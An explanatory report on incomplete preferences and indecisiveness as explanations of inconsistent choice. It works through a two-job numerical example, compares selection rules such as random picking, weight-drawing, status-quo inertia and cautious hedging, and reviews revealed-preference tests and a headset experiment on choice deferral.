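# Indecisiveness and incomplete preferences as sources of inconsistent choice

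## What it means to have no settled ranking

A person weighing two job offers picks the first on Monday and the second on Thursday, though the offers have not changed and the person has learned nothing new about either. Citing experiments going back to 1969, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) note in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* that people often choose differently in apparently identical situations, even minutes apart. Economists and psychologists call this pattern stochastic choice and describe it with probabilities. For example, this person might take the first job six times in ten and the second four times in ten.

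One explanation is that the person has no favourite. Neither job seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, and any answer the person gives under pressure is partly arbitrary. Economists call this having incomplete preferences and have studied it since the 1960s. Philosophers have a parallel literature on what they call incommensurable values. The idea also matters to people who build preference learners, which are statistical or AI systems that infer what a person wants from choices or comparisons, because a system that assumes a complete ranking will produce one even if the person doesn't have one.

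### Ties and gaps

A person's preference relation is the set of "at least as good as" judgements they hold over pairs of options. They prefer x to y if they judge x at least as good as y but do not judge y at least as good as x. If they judge each at least as good as the other, they are indifferent. If they hold neither judgement, the pair is unranked and they are indecisive between x and y.

Preferences are complete if they rank every pair of options, and incomplete otherwise. They are transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. Standard economics usually requires both. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, point out that the opening pages of a leading graduate textbook define rational preferences as complete and transitive. But von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose expected utility theory most later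 work builds on, allowed that it might be more realistic to admit cases where someone can't say which of two options he prefers, and can't say that they are equally desirable either.

Different fields use "complete" differently. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), a paper on learning preferences from answers, lets people reply "I prefer this", "I prefer that" or "I am indecisive", and calls their preferences complete because they always give one of the three replies. From here on, this report uses the economists' sense, in which a person who truly cannot rank two options has incomplete preferences, whatever replies the questionnaire allows.

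Indifference and indecisiveness are easy to confuse because a person in either state has no preference between the two options. The two states sometimes feel different. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, remarks that someone torn between options may feel a turbulent, "tortured ambivalence", which nobody feels over two identical banknotes. But feelings are a poor test. A better one is to add a small, clear improvement, which philosophers call a sweetening, to one option and see whether it settles the choice. Someone indifferent between two banknotes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone torn between two careers will usually stay torn if one of the salaries goes up by a pound a year.

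The test relies on transitivity. Suppose a person has no preference between A and B, and A+ is a slightly better version of A. If the person considered A and B equally good, they would also have to consider A+ better than B. So a person who prefers A+ to A, but does not prefer A+ to B, cannot have been indifferent between A and B. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, illustrate the argument with Joseph Raz's choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. The version for preferences is older than Raz's. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

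Ok and Tserenjigmid state the same idea more generally, following Eliaz and Ok's *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006). A person is indifferent between two options only if both stand in the same relation to every third option. If some z beats one but not the other, the person does not regard them as equivalent. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of "x plus ε dollars", which beats x but may well not beat y.

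Philosophers still dispute what the argument proves about value. John Broome and others hold that "better than" is a vague predicate, like "bald", so it may be indeterminate which of the two careers is better, yet not false that one of them is. Ruth Chang holds that the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Both views concern how good the careers are, and on either one a person's preferences can have a gap. One objection does apply to preferences as well. There may be a true ranking that the person does not know, and this is a rival explanation, discussed below, of why people change their answers.

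### The two jobs in numbers

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, mentions a thrilling job in a city far away from one's friends. Let A = (10, 4) be such a job, where the first number scores the work and the second scores closeness to friends. Let B = (6, 9) be a duller job near home. The person choosing between them is certain of these scores.

To compare the jobs, the person has to decide how much the work counts against the friends. Call the weight on the work w, so that the weight on friends is 1 − w, and the total for a job with scores (a, b) is

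wa + (1 − w)b.

A person with complete preferences of this form has one value of w, but to the person in the example, every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable and none seems more their own than another. If the distant employer improves its offer by half a point on both attributes, the new offer is A+ = (10.5, 4.5).

| Weight on the work | Total for A | Total for A+ | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
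| 0.30 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.50 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.56 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 0.70 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

A+ beats A by exactly half a point at every weight, so the person prefers A+ to A without hesitation. Whether A beats B depends on the weight, w. A totals 4 + 6w and B totals 9 − 3w, so B is ahead when w is below 5/9 (about 0.56) and A is ahead when w is above it. The sweetening lowers the crossing point to 0.50 for A+ and B. Both crossing points are inside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so A and B are unranked, and so are A+ and B.

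By contrast, a second person's weight is settled at exactly 5/9. A and B are equally good for this person, at about 7.3 points each. Replacing A with A+ breaks the tie, because A+ scores about 7.8. The two people might give the same erratic answers when asked about A and B, so only their response to A+ distinguishes them.

A large enough sweetening settles any pair in this example. The distant employer would have to add more than 2.3 points to both attributes for A to beat B even at w = 0.3, where A does worst. The employer near home would have to add more than 1.3 points to both for B to win at w = 0.7. The person cannot rank the jobs between those limits, and the width of this band, 3.6 points, is a natural measure of how undecided they are. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use a similar measure for gambles. It is the difference between the highest and lowest sure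 sums of money that a person cannot rank against a given gamble. For someone with complete preferences, the difference is zero.

The example also shows how limited a gap in a ranking can be. The person has no fixed exchange rate between interesting work and nearby friends, but they rank A+ over A and would rank any job over B if it beat B on both counts. As Chang warns, the lack of a common unit does not mean that nothing can be compared. If the person came to feel that only weights between 0.6 and 0.7 were reasonable, they would still have no single exchange rate, but they would prefer A to B.

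### Many utility functions in place of one

A utility function assigns a number to each option, and in the standard theory a person prefers whichever option has the higher number. Representing the preferences of the person in the example takes a set of these functions, one for each weight, which economists call a multi-utility representation. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) defines x as at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every utility function u in the set. If some functions assign a higher number to x and others assign a higher number to y, the two options are unranked. Preferences are complete, as in the standard theory, when the set contains only one function.

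The set works like a committee that can act only by unanimous vote. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) likewise interprets an incomplete preference as the result of unanimity among a family of complete ones. The members may be different people, or the different tastes that one person thinks they might come to have. In the job example, two members, one at each end of the range, are enough to determine the whole ranking. The difference between two totals changes at a constant rate as w rises, so an option that wins at both 0.3 and 0.7 also wins at every weight in between.

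In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person who ranks all gambles consistently behaves as if maximizing the expected value of one utility function. Robert Aumann (1962) was the first to develop a parallel theory without the assumption that a person can compare any two alternatives, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought that this assumption, like other axioms, described people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for how they should choose. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms (quoted in Karni and Vierø). In a correction two years later, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though true whenever a finite number of linear functions define the preference order. The job example, with its two end weights, meets this condition.

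Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) established the general result for gambles in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They showed that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms always have a multi-utility representation, whether or not they are complete. They also showed that the set of utilities is unique "in a well-defined sense". The qualification is needed because different sets can produce the same ranking, as the two end weights and the full range of weights do here. Even this limited uniqueness means that the spread of a person's utilities is a fact about their preferences, which an analyst can't widen or narrow at will.

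There is an old argument that nobody should have such preferences. Suppose the person already holds A+. Someone offers to swap it for B, and the person agrees, since B is not worse. Someone then offers to swap B for A, and the person agrees, since A is not worse than B. They have now traded A+ for A, which they consider worse, and a trader could charge them for the swaps. Truman Bewley answered this argument in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which circulated from 1986 and was printed as Bewley (2002). He proposed that people show inertia, meaning that they give up what they have only for something they prefer. A person with inertia who holds A+ refuses B, so the trades never begin. Bewley concedes that rationality permits inertia but does not require it. Inertia is also little help to someone choosing between two new job offers, who holds neither job. Without inertia, he writes, choices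 between incomparable options would be arbitrary, which is the situation of the person on Monday and Thursday.

### Unsure what one wants, or unsure what will happen

The gap in the job example comes from tastes, because the person knows what each job is like but not how much each feature should count. A gap can also come from beliefs, as when someone knows what they want but cannot say how likely each outcome is.

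Nielsen and Rigotti use insurance to distinguish unsettled beliefs from unsettled tastes. If a policy costs £200 and pays £1,000 when the buyer falls ill, a buyer who cares only about average returns should take it if the chance of illness is above 20 per cent. If this buyer can say only that the chance is between 10 and 30 per cent, they cannot rank buying against not buying because their beliefs are unsettled. Another buyer may know that the chance is exactly 15 per cent. The policy then costs more than the £150 it pays on average, so it suits only people who dislike risk enough to pay for safety. If this buyer cannot say how much they dislike risk, they cannot rank the two options because their tastes are unsettled.

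Bewley's theory models indecisiveness about beliefs. It keeps one utility function and replaces the single probability estimate with a set of probability distributions, so one gamble is better than another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. The theory of Aumann and of Dubra and colleagues models indecisiveness about tastes by keeping the probabilities fixed and varying the utility function. A 2013 model by Galaabaatar and Karni allows both to vary and requires agreement across every combination of the two. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) gives the taste-only model its own axioms and shows that, under a partial form of completeness, a person's indecisiveness must come entirely from beliefs or entirely from tastes.

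Information can close a gap in beliefs, so better statistics on illness would help the first buyer but not the second. *Optimal Consumption--Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) similarly distinguishes an investor's lack of knowledge about the market from imprecision in the investor's own preferences. Tastes can leave a medical choice unsettled even when the prognosis is clear. Karni and Vierø describe a patient choosing between a treatment that adds 20 years at 70 per cent quality of life and one that adds 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second. But a patient may have no settled view on whether multiplying is the right way to trade length against quality, and more medical data will not give them one.

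Nielsen and Rigotti also tried to find out whether beliefs or tastes are the larger source of gaps in people's rankings. They asked people online to rank gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and let them say when they could not rank a pair. Of those who said they were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent left at least one pair unranked. So did 36 per cent of those who said they were certain of the probability, and vague beliefs cannot explain their gaps. When the experimenters reran the study with stated odds of one half or one third, the same share of people reported gaps. The comparison between 43 and 36 per cent is weak evidence, because people judged their own certainty and were not paid for accuracy. The version with stated odds avoids this problem and also supports the conclusion that most of the difficulty in simple gambles comes from tastes.

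### Other reasons for changing one's answer

None of this shows that the person with two job offers has incomplete preferences. Danan (2005) observes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that an undecided person made to choose will take something, and someone with complete preferences could have made the same choice. Repeated choices provide more evidence than a single forced choice, but other accounts explain them too. The three most important all assume that the person has a complete ranking.

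The first is error. The person has one weight and one ranking, but misreads, tires or slips, and does so more often when the options are close in value. The usual formula is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing x from a menu S is

P(x from S) = exp(βu(x)) / Σ exp(βu(y)),

where the sum runs over every option y in the menu. It is a version of an older rule due to Luce, in which each option has a positive weight and wins in proportion to it; here the weight is the exponential of utility. For a pair of options the formula reduces to

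ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β [u(A) − u(B)],

and in this form statisticians know it as the logit or Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of a choice are proportional to the utility difference. The number β measures how reliably the person follows their own ranking. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 1 they choose an option that is one point better about 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 3 about 95 per cent. The model has no place for an unranked pair. Whenever someone splits their choices evenly between two options, the formula implies that the two are equally good to them.

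Tastes may also fluctuate. In a random utility model, the person draws a new complete ranking at each choice and follows it without error. On Monday the work matters more to them, w is 0.65, and A is clearly better. By Thursday they miss their friends, w has dropped to 0.4, and B is clearly better. The weights could be the same ones, from 0.3 to 0.7, that made up the committee above, which makes the two accounts hard to tell apart. An undecided person consults all the weights at once and reaches no verdict, whereas a person with fluctuating tastes has one weight at a time and is never in doubt. Sweetening separates these two less neatly than it separates indecisiveness from indifference, because B still beats A+ on any day when w is below 0.50.

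Finally, the person may have complete preferences but know them only imperfectly. Their true weight might be 0.52, which makes B slightly better than A, while they can tell by introspection only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. They would then hesitate, change their answers and remain undecided after a half-point sweetening, just as someone with incomplete preferences would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the corresponding view about value, on which the two careers do have a ranking but we don't know it. A month's trial in each job, or enough careful questions, would bring such a person closer to discovering their true weight. If their preferences were incomplete, there would be no true weight to discover, and any weight they settled on through experience would be a new preference.

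## How an unranked pair becomes a variable choice

The person in the job example cannot rank the duller job near home, B, against either the distant job, A, or its improved version, A+, but will still accept one when employers need an answer. To predict which one, a theory of incomplete preferences also needs a selection rule, which turns an unranked pair into a choice. Economists have proposed several selection rules, and they give quite different choice probabilities for the same person with the same range of weights.

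### Picking any job that nothing beats

The simplest rule is to discard every option that another available option beats, then pick arbitrarily among the rest, which economists call the undominated options. Neither A nor B beats the other, so a person with no bias towards either takes each half the time. The same is true of A+ and B, so the half-point sweetening doesn't change the odds, and neither does any other improvement of up to 2.3 points. Beyond that, the distant job beats B at every weight, and the probability of choosing it rises from a half to one. If all three jobs are on offer, the person never takes A, because A+ beats it, and splits their choices between A+ and B.

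The even split is an extra assumption, because a person's preferences determine only which jobs they would ever accept from a given menu. Someone who tends to take whichever job is listed first might choose A over B eight times in ten and still be picking arbitrarily.

The weak axiom of revealed preference is the standard consistency condition for these lists of acceptable options. Suppose a person sometimes accepts x when y is available. Then whenever they would accept y from a menu that also contains x, they must be willing to accept x too. The picker breaks this rule because they would accept A when B is the alternative, but from the menu of three they would accept B and never A.

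Eliaz and Ok proposed a weaker condition. If C(S) is the set of options a person would accept from a menu S, the condition requires an option x in S to belong to C(S) if, for every y in C(S) and not just one, there is some menu containing y from which the person would accept x. The picker would accept A from some menu containing B but from no menu containing A+, so the condition does not require the picker to accept A from the menu of three, and the picker satisfies it. Eliaz and Ok showed that people who meet this condition choose as if they were picking the undominated options of a preference relation that may have gaps. An observer with the complete lists could therefore find the gaps.

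In practice, observers see one choice at a time and have to infer the lists from repeated choices. A person who accepts a job with probability one half has only about one chance in a thousand of passing it over ten times running. If the probability is one tenth, the chance is 35 per cent, and an observer who saw this happen would wrongly conclude that the job was unacceptable.

### Drawing a weight

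Another possibility is that the person settles each choice by whichever reasonable weight comes to mind. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, the person takes A over B whenever the weight comes out above 5/9, so

P(A over B) = (0.7 − 5/9) / (0.7 − 0.3) ≈ 0.36.

The crossing point for A+ is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.2/0.4, or 0.50, so this person does respond to a small sweetening. Adding δ points to both of A's scores makes the probability (1.3 + δ)/3.6, as long as the result lies between zero and one. The 3.6 is the width of the band within which the person cannot rank the jobs, so the more undecided they are, the less each extra half point changes the probability.

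Edi Karni has developed theories of this kind. *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2015) assumes that a randomly selected state of mind governs each actual choice. It also models how people perceive the random process behind their own changes of mind. In *Irresolute choice behavior* (Karni, 2024), random signals govern decisions, both with and without risk, including how to choose an investment portfolio.

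Choosing by a randomly drawn weight also fits a random utility model, since each weight ranks all the jobs. A second person who is never in doubt, but whose weight on interesting work varies uniformly over time between 0.3 and 0.7, would choose with the same frequencies from every menu. An observer cannot tell from these frequencies which of the two people is undecided, however many choices they count.

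With these three jobs, someone whose tastes change from day to day can show the same pattern of choices as the picker. Suppose their weight is 0.3 on half of all days and 0.7 on the other half. They choose B on the 0.3 days and the distant job on the 0.7 days, whether or not the employer has added the half point. So if a small sweetening leaves the choice probability unchanged, that does not prove that the person has a gap in their preferences.

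Picking and drawing a weight lead to different choices when a compromise is available. Let C = (7.3, 7.3) be a job in a nearby town, fairly interesting and fairly close to friends. Its total is 7.3 at every weight. It beats A at weights below 0.55 and beats B at weights above about 0.57, so the person cannot rank it against either. Someone who draws a weight chooses C over A 62.5 per cent of the time and C over B a third of the time. From a menu of all three, an unbiased picker would choose C a third of the time, but someone who draws a weight would never choose it, because no weight is both below 0.55 and above 0.57.

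In random utility models, removing other jobs from a list never makes a remaining job less likely to be chosen. Whichever ranking the person happens to draw, a job that comes top of the full list still comes top after others are removed. Economists call this property regularity. An observer can check for it, and so can distinguish any selection rule that violates it from fluctuating tastes.

The picker can violate it. Suppose the distant employer offers A+, A and a rearranged version of A, (10.2, 3.8), which the person cannot rank against A. A+ beats the other two, so the person chooses between A+ and B and picks B half the time. If the employer withdraws A+, three undominated jobs remain and the person picks B only a third of the time. This violation depends on the person being equally likely to pick each undominated job. Someone who first chose between the two employers would not commit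 it.

### Staying with what one has

Under Bewley's inertia rule, a person moves only to something they prefer, so someone who cannot rank jobs A and B keeps whichever one they already have when offered the other. Two people with identical preferences therefore choose differently, without any randomness, if they start with different jobs, and so does one person asked on two occasions who has a different job each time.

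Behavioural economists have usually explained this attachment by assuming that preferences change with possessions, so that getting a job makes the person value it more. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as a different agent whenever their possessions change, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off. Incomplete preferences explain the same behaviour without a change in what the person wants. Whether the person has job A or job B, they can rank the options they are able to compare in the same way.

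Inertia can also affect the choice of someone who has no job yet, if they consider the offers one at a time. They provisionally accept the first and replace it only when a later one is clearly better. Faced with A+ and B, this person takes whichever they see first, so each is chosen half the time if the order is random. Adding A changes these odds, even though nobody would choose A over A+. The person now ends up with B only if it comes first of the three, which happens a third of the time. If either of the other two comes first, they end up with A+, because they trade A for A+ as soon as they see it. Adding a worse version of A+ therefore raises its share from a half to two thirds. This increase violates regularity, so no random utility model can produce it. Marketing researchers call the pattern the attraction effect, and it has other explanations besides incomplete preferences.

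### Hedging against the worst weight

Some people may randomize on purpose, because they would rather have a lottery over the two jobs than either job for certain. Mark Machina pointed out in 1985 that this would be reasonable for someone whose preferences over lotteries favour mixtures. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a general theory and developed a special case in which people favour mixtures because they have several utility functions and are cautious about which one to use.

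A cautious person judges each job by the weight that makes it look worst. A is worth 5.8, its total at a weight of 0.3, and B is worth 6.9, its total at 0.7. A lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise has an average total of

p(4 + 6w) + (1 − p)(9 − 3w) = 9 − 5p + (9p − 3)w.

At p = 1/3 the last term disappears and the lottery is worth 7.33 whatever the weight. At any other p, the lottery is worth less than that in the worst case, which is a weight of 0.7 if p is lower and 0.3 if p is higher. The person therefore chooses A one time in three, and would give up to 0.43 points to have this lottery instead of B.

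Replacing A with A+ raises the value of the best lottery to 7.5 but leaves the probability at one third. The extra half point is the same at every weight, so the mixture that balances the two extremes does not change. The hedger's choices look as unresponsive as the picker's, even though the hedger is following a plan and the picker is choosing arbitrarily.

The following table gives the chance of taking the distant job over B after the distant employer raises both of that job's scores by the same number of points.

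| Selection rule | Nothing added | 0.5 added | 2 added | 2.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking without bias | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Drawing a weight | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Staying, with the distant job in hand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staying, with B in hand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious hedging | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

The calculation for hedging assumes that a point at one weight is worth the same as a point at another. The other rules need only know which job wins at each weight, but the hedger compares 5.8 at one weight with 6.9 at a different one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues deal with this problem by working with gambles over money. For each utility function they find the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is exactly as good as the gamble, and they keep the lowest of these sums. The person then chooses the mixture for which the lowest sum is as high as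 possible:

maximize, over mixtures p of the options, the minimum over v in W of v⁻¹(E_p(v)).

Here W is the set of utility functions, E_p(v) is the expected utility of the mixture according to v, and v⁻¹ converts that utility back into a sum of money, which can be compared across utility functions even when the utilities themselves can't.

This procedure gives the hedger a complete ranking of lotteries. They still have several utility functions, but they combine them cautiously, so they are no longer undecided about which lottery to choose. It is less clear whether they can keep to the plan. If the lottery produces A, the hedger has a job worth 5.8 by their cautious standard, and would rather swap it for B or draw again. The theory assumes that people care only about the overall chances of each outcome, which isn't true of someone who reconsiders after the draw.

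The compromise job, C, shows why hedging conflicts with regularity. A lottery that gives A one third of the time and B two thirds averages 7.33 on both scores, slightly better than C's 7.3. The hedger therefore randomizes between A and B when all three jobs are available, and never takes C. But A and B are attractive only in combination. If B is withdrawn, A's worst case is 5.8 and C's is 7.3, so the hedger takes C every time. Removing B therefore lowers the probability of choosing A from one third to zero.

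Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, in their continuous model, anyone who randomizes for a reason other than a tie must violate regularity somewhere. Someone who randomizes only over ties has no taste for mixtures. Their model and random utility overlap only for a person with one utility function who randomizes over ties. Observing how choices change when an option is withdrawn can therefore distinguish hedging from fluctuating tastes, which counting choices from a single menu cannot do.

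The cautious version also connects random choice with the older finding that many people overvalue certainty. Every utility function that increases with money gives £50 in cash a certainty equivalent of £50, so caution does not lower the value of a sure sum. A gamble has a different certainty equivalent under each function, and the cautious person counts only the lowest. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, with finitely many utility functions, a person has a strict desire to randomize if and only if they have this bias towards certainty.

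Judging everything by the worst weight is extremely cautious. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, proposes a smoother rule that uses every utility function. He treats each function as a self with some probability, and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of φ(EU) across the selves, where EU is a self's expected utility from the lottery. Because φ is concave, disagreement among the selves lowers the value.

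In one of Qiu's examples, two selves are equally likely. Option x is worth 1 to one self and 0 to the other, a sure payment is worth y to both, and φ(u) = 1 − e^(−u). The best probability of choosing x is then ln[(1 − y)/y] when y lies between about 0.27 and 0.5. It is about 0.85 at y = 0.3 and about 0.41 at y = 0.4, so the person shifts gradually from x to the payment as the payment rises. In the job example, with equally likely selves at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the same φ gives A a probability of about 0.17 and A+ a probability of 0.33, so a smooth hedger responds to sweetening, much like someone who draws a weight.

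It is unclear whether many people hedge. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment, preregistered in 2025, in which fewer than 15 per cent of observations fit a strict preference for mixtures. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) counts hedging as one of three sources of deliberate randomization in its data, alongside indifference and incomplete preferences.

### Working back from choices to motives

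An observer usually has to work backwards from a record of how often a person chose each option from each menu to what could have produced it. Ok and Tserenjigmid give tests for three motives: indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation. The tests for indifference and indecisiveness depend only on whether the person ever chooses an option from a given menu, not on how often.

A person's choice record can be attributed to indifference only if there is a complete ranking under which the options they sometimes choose from each menu are exactly those that are best or tied for best. We can work out what this ranking would have to be from their choices between pairs. If the person always chooses x over y, x is better, and if they sometimes choose each, the two are tied. The sweetening argument, applied to choice frequencies instead of judgements, shows that no such ranking fits the records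 of a picker or a weight-drawer. B would have to be tied with both A and A+, so A and A+ would also be tied, yet the person always chooses A+ over A.

The second test allows the ranking to have gaps. The person must sometimes choose an option exactly when no other option on the menu beats it. Ok and Tserenjigmid call this choice "induced by lack of strict preference", because the person may also randomize over ties, and they show that it is equivalent to two conditions:

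- If a person sometimes chooses x from a menu, they sometimes choose x from every smaller menu that contains it.
- Take the options that a person sometimes chooses from a menu. If x is on the menu and the person sometimes chooses x when paired with each of them, they sometimes choose x from the whole menu.

Records of choices among A, A+ and B pass the test whether the person picks or draws a weight. Under Eliaz and Ok's definition of indifference, only one ranking fits these records, and it leaves A and B unranked.

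The third motive is experimentation. A diner with a favourite dish may occasionally order something else to see what it is like. To fit this motive, choices must be consistent with a complete ranking in which the options chosen most often are the best and better options are tried at least as often as worse ones. This test therefore uses the order of the frequencies. In the job example, the picker fails because the even splits would make B tied with both A and A+, which again contradicts the clear preference for A+ over A. The person who draws a weight passes, with A+ and B tied for first place and A below them.

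The same record, 36 per cent for A and 50 per cent for A+, could therefore come from a person who is undecided between A and B or from one who prefers B and occasionally tries A. Whether an adviser who steers the person from A to B has helped them depends on which is true. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge this limitation and describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. If a person fails the test for a motive, something else must explain why their choices vary, but something else may explain it even if they pass.

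Failing the indecisiveness test does not show that a person's preferences are complete, either. Someone who draws a weight sometimes takes C over A and sometimes takes C over B, but never takes C from all three, which breaks the second condition. A random utility model passes only if, whenever all its rankings put something on the menu above x, there is a single option that they all put above x. Here every ranking puts A or B above C, but A beats C only at some weights and B only at others. The cautious hedger breaks the first condition by sometimes taking A from the menu of three but never from a menu of A and C. Both people have the same gaps in their preferences as the picker. The test detects indecisiveness only in someone willing to choose any undominated option, so it partly tests the selection rule.

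The method gives an odd result for the Luce model, the family that includes the Boltzmann model. In Luce's original version, every option has some chance of being chosen from every menu, so the model automatically passes the indifference test with a ranking in which everything is tied. By this standard, a person who takes x over y 99 times in 100 could be indifferent between them. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that such a person prefers x and occasionally slips or changes mood. The model also passes the experimentation test, with the natural ranking from highest weight to lowest.

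The original Luce model gives every option a positive chance of being chosen, so it cannot reproduce the choices of someone who is undecided about some pairs and certain about others. Suppose an analyst fits it to the person who draws a weight. That person chooses A over B 36 per cent of the time and A+ over B half the time. The model then implies that they choose A+ over A about 64 per cent of the time, when they actually do so every time.

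A modified version, the threshold Luce model, does better. The person first discards any option whose Luce weight falls too far below the highest on the menu, then chooses among the rest in proportion to their weights. Suppose three options have weights of 2, 3 and 4, and the person discards an option when another's weight is more than one and a half times as large. They always choose 4 over 2, but choose 3 over 2 with probability 0.6 and 4 over 3 with probability 0.57. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that every model of this kind passes the indecisiveness test. In this case, the person prefers 4 to 2 and cannot rank the other two pairs. The model also passes the experimentation test, with a complete ranking of 4 over 3 over 2, so the ambiguity remains even when the formula allows a clear preference.

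### What random picking can cost

Picking at random does not protect a person from the losing swaps from A+ to B to A. If they accept each swap with probability one half, they have a one in four chance of ending up with A after two offers from a trader. If the trader keeps repeating the offers, they are certain to end up with A eventually. The trader can then sell them A+ again for a fee worth almost half a point and start over. On average, the picker gives up A+ after two offers, gives up B after two more, and buys A+ back on the next, so they pay the fee about once every five offers.

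Someone who draws a new weight for each offer loses in the same way, paying about one fee in every six offers. Each swap looks like an improvement at the weight they draw, but A is worse than A+ at every weight. Someone who randomizes between two equally good options avoids this loss, because anything worse than one option is also worse than the other, so they would refuse the swap that completes the loss.

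*Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) proves that this difference holds generally. Systematically randomizing between options that a person cannot rank can lead to a chain of decisions that loses money, but randomizing between equally good options cannot. People can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting one of the unranked options. The person with the job offers could decide to act as though their weight were 0.6. They would then rank A+ first, A second and B third, and no series of swaps could take them from A+ to A. Their choices would also stop varying and would look exactly like those of someone with complete preferences, so careful people's indecisiveness may be hard to detect in choice data.

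Mandler defends a different way out, which does not require people to act on a ranking they do not have. In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), Mandler argues that people can violate completeness or transitivity without harming themselves, provided they keep the status quo until someone offers an unambiguous improvement. Their choices can still form a cycle. Someone following this rule keeps B when offered A+, keeps A when offered B, and exchanges A for A+. These choices do not all start from the same option, and no series of trades leaves the person with something worse than they had. They look irrational only when the starting points are left out and they are recorded as "B over A+, A over B, A+ over A". Mandler had already called such patterns rational in the title of *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005).

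Keeping the status quo protects what a person has but can make them miss an opportunity. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who can exchange A for B and, only if they do, can then exchange B for A+, which is better than A. A person who moves only for a clear improvement refuses B and so never gets the chance to take A+. To avoid this, they have to look ahead and treat B as a step towards A+.

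A less restrictive rule than staying put lets the person swap freely between unranked options, provided they never accept anything worse than an option they have already given up. After exchanging A+ for B, they refuse A because it is worse than A+. The first exchange can still be arbitrary, so their choices between A+ and B may vary from one occasion to the next without exposing them to the sure loss. Their choice between A and B depends on their history. If they have never had A+, they may take either job, but if they gave up A+ to get B, they will always keep B. A random utility model that draws a new ranking for each choice, regardless of earlier choices, cannot produce this difference.

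## What happens when people are forced to choose

Suppose an experimenter makes the person with the job offers choose from every pair of jobs, and the person picks arbitrarily whenever they cannot rank the two. They always take A+ over A. One time in four, they also take A over B and B over A+, which completes a cycle. If the experimenter lets them decline, they decline both pairs that include B and choose only between A and A+, so they cannot contradict themselves. Luce and Raiffa warned in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". If they were right, people who are allowed to decline a choice should be more consistent in the choices they make.

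### Choosing a headset, or not

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* and believe they were the first to do so. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, one in 2013–14 and one in 2018. Both used five headsets that cost about the same but were hard to compare. For example, some were basic models from well-known brands, while the only wireless one came from a little-known brand. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, and the other could click "I'm not choosing now" instead.

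At the end, a computer drew one of these menus for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 of their participation money in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who switched from the headset they had originally picked lost £4 or £6. Deferring therefore cost less than switching, and the expected cost was very small. Each deferral in the second experiment carried a 1 in 104 chance of losing 50p, an average of about half a penny.

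About 35 per cent of the free-choice group deferred at least once, and these participants deferred at nearly half the menus. In the first experiment, they may have deferred to get more information, since participants knew they could try on the headsets before the final choice. In the second experiment, participants could not try them on, but they deferred about as often.

To score consistency, Costa-Gomes and colleagues ignored the deferrals and looked for contradictions among the remaining choices. The simplest contradiction is to choose x from a menu that contains y and then y from a menu that contains x, which breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. They also looked for longer cycles, but everyone who had one also had a direct reversal. In the forced-choice group, 57 per cent of people (73 of 128) had no contradictions, compared with 71 per cent (109 of 154) in the free-choice group.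 The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are combined, but not in either one alone.

Two other indices measure how serious the contradictions were. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of choices that must be discarded for the rest to fit a single complete ranking. It averaged 0.88 under forced choice and 0.65 under free choice. The swaps index also counts how far down the best-fitting ranking each discarded choice was. If someone takes x over y, z over x and z over y, but then takes y from all three, only the last choice has to be discarded. The swaps score is two, because y is two places below z. It averaged 0.97 under forced choice and 0.72 under free choice. Most people in both groups were therefore close to having a complete ranking, and forcing them to choose added about one inconsistent choice for every four people.

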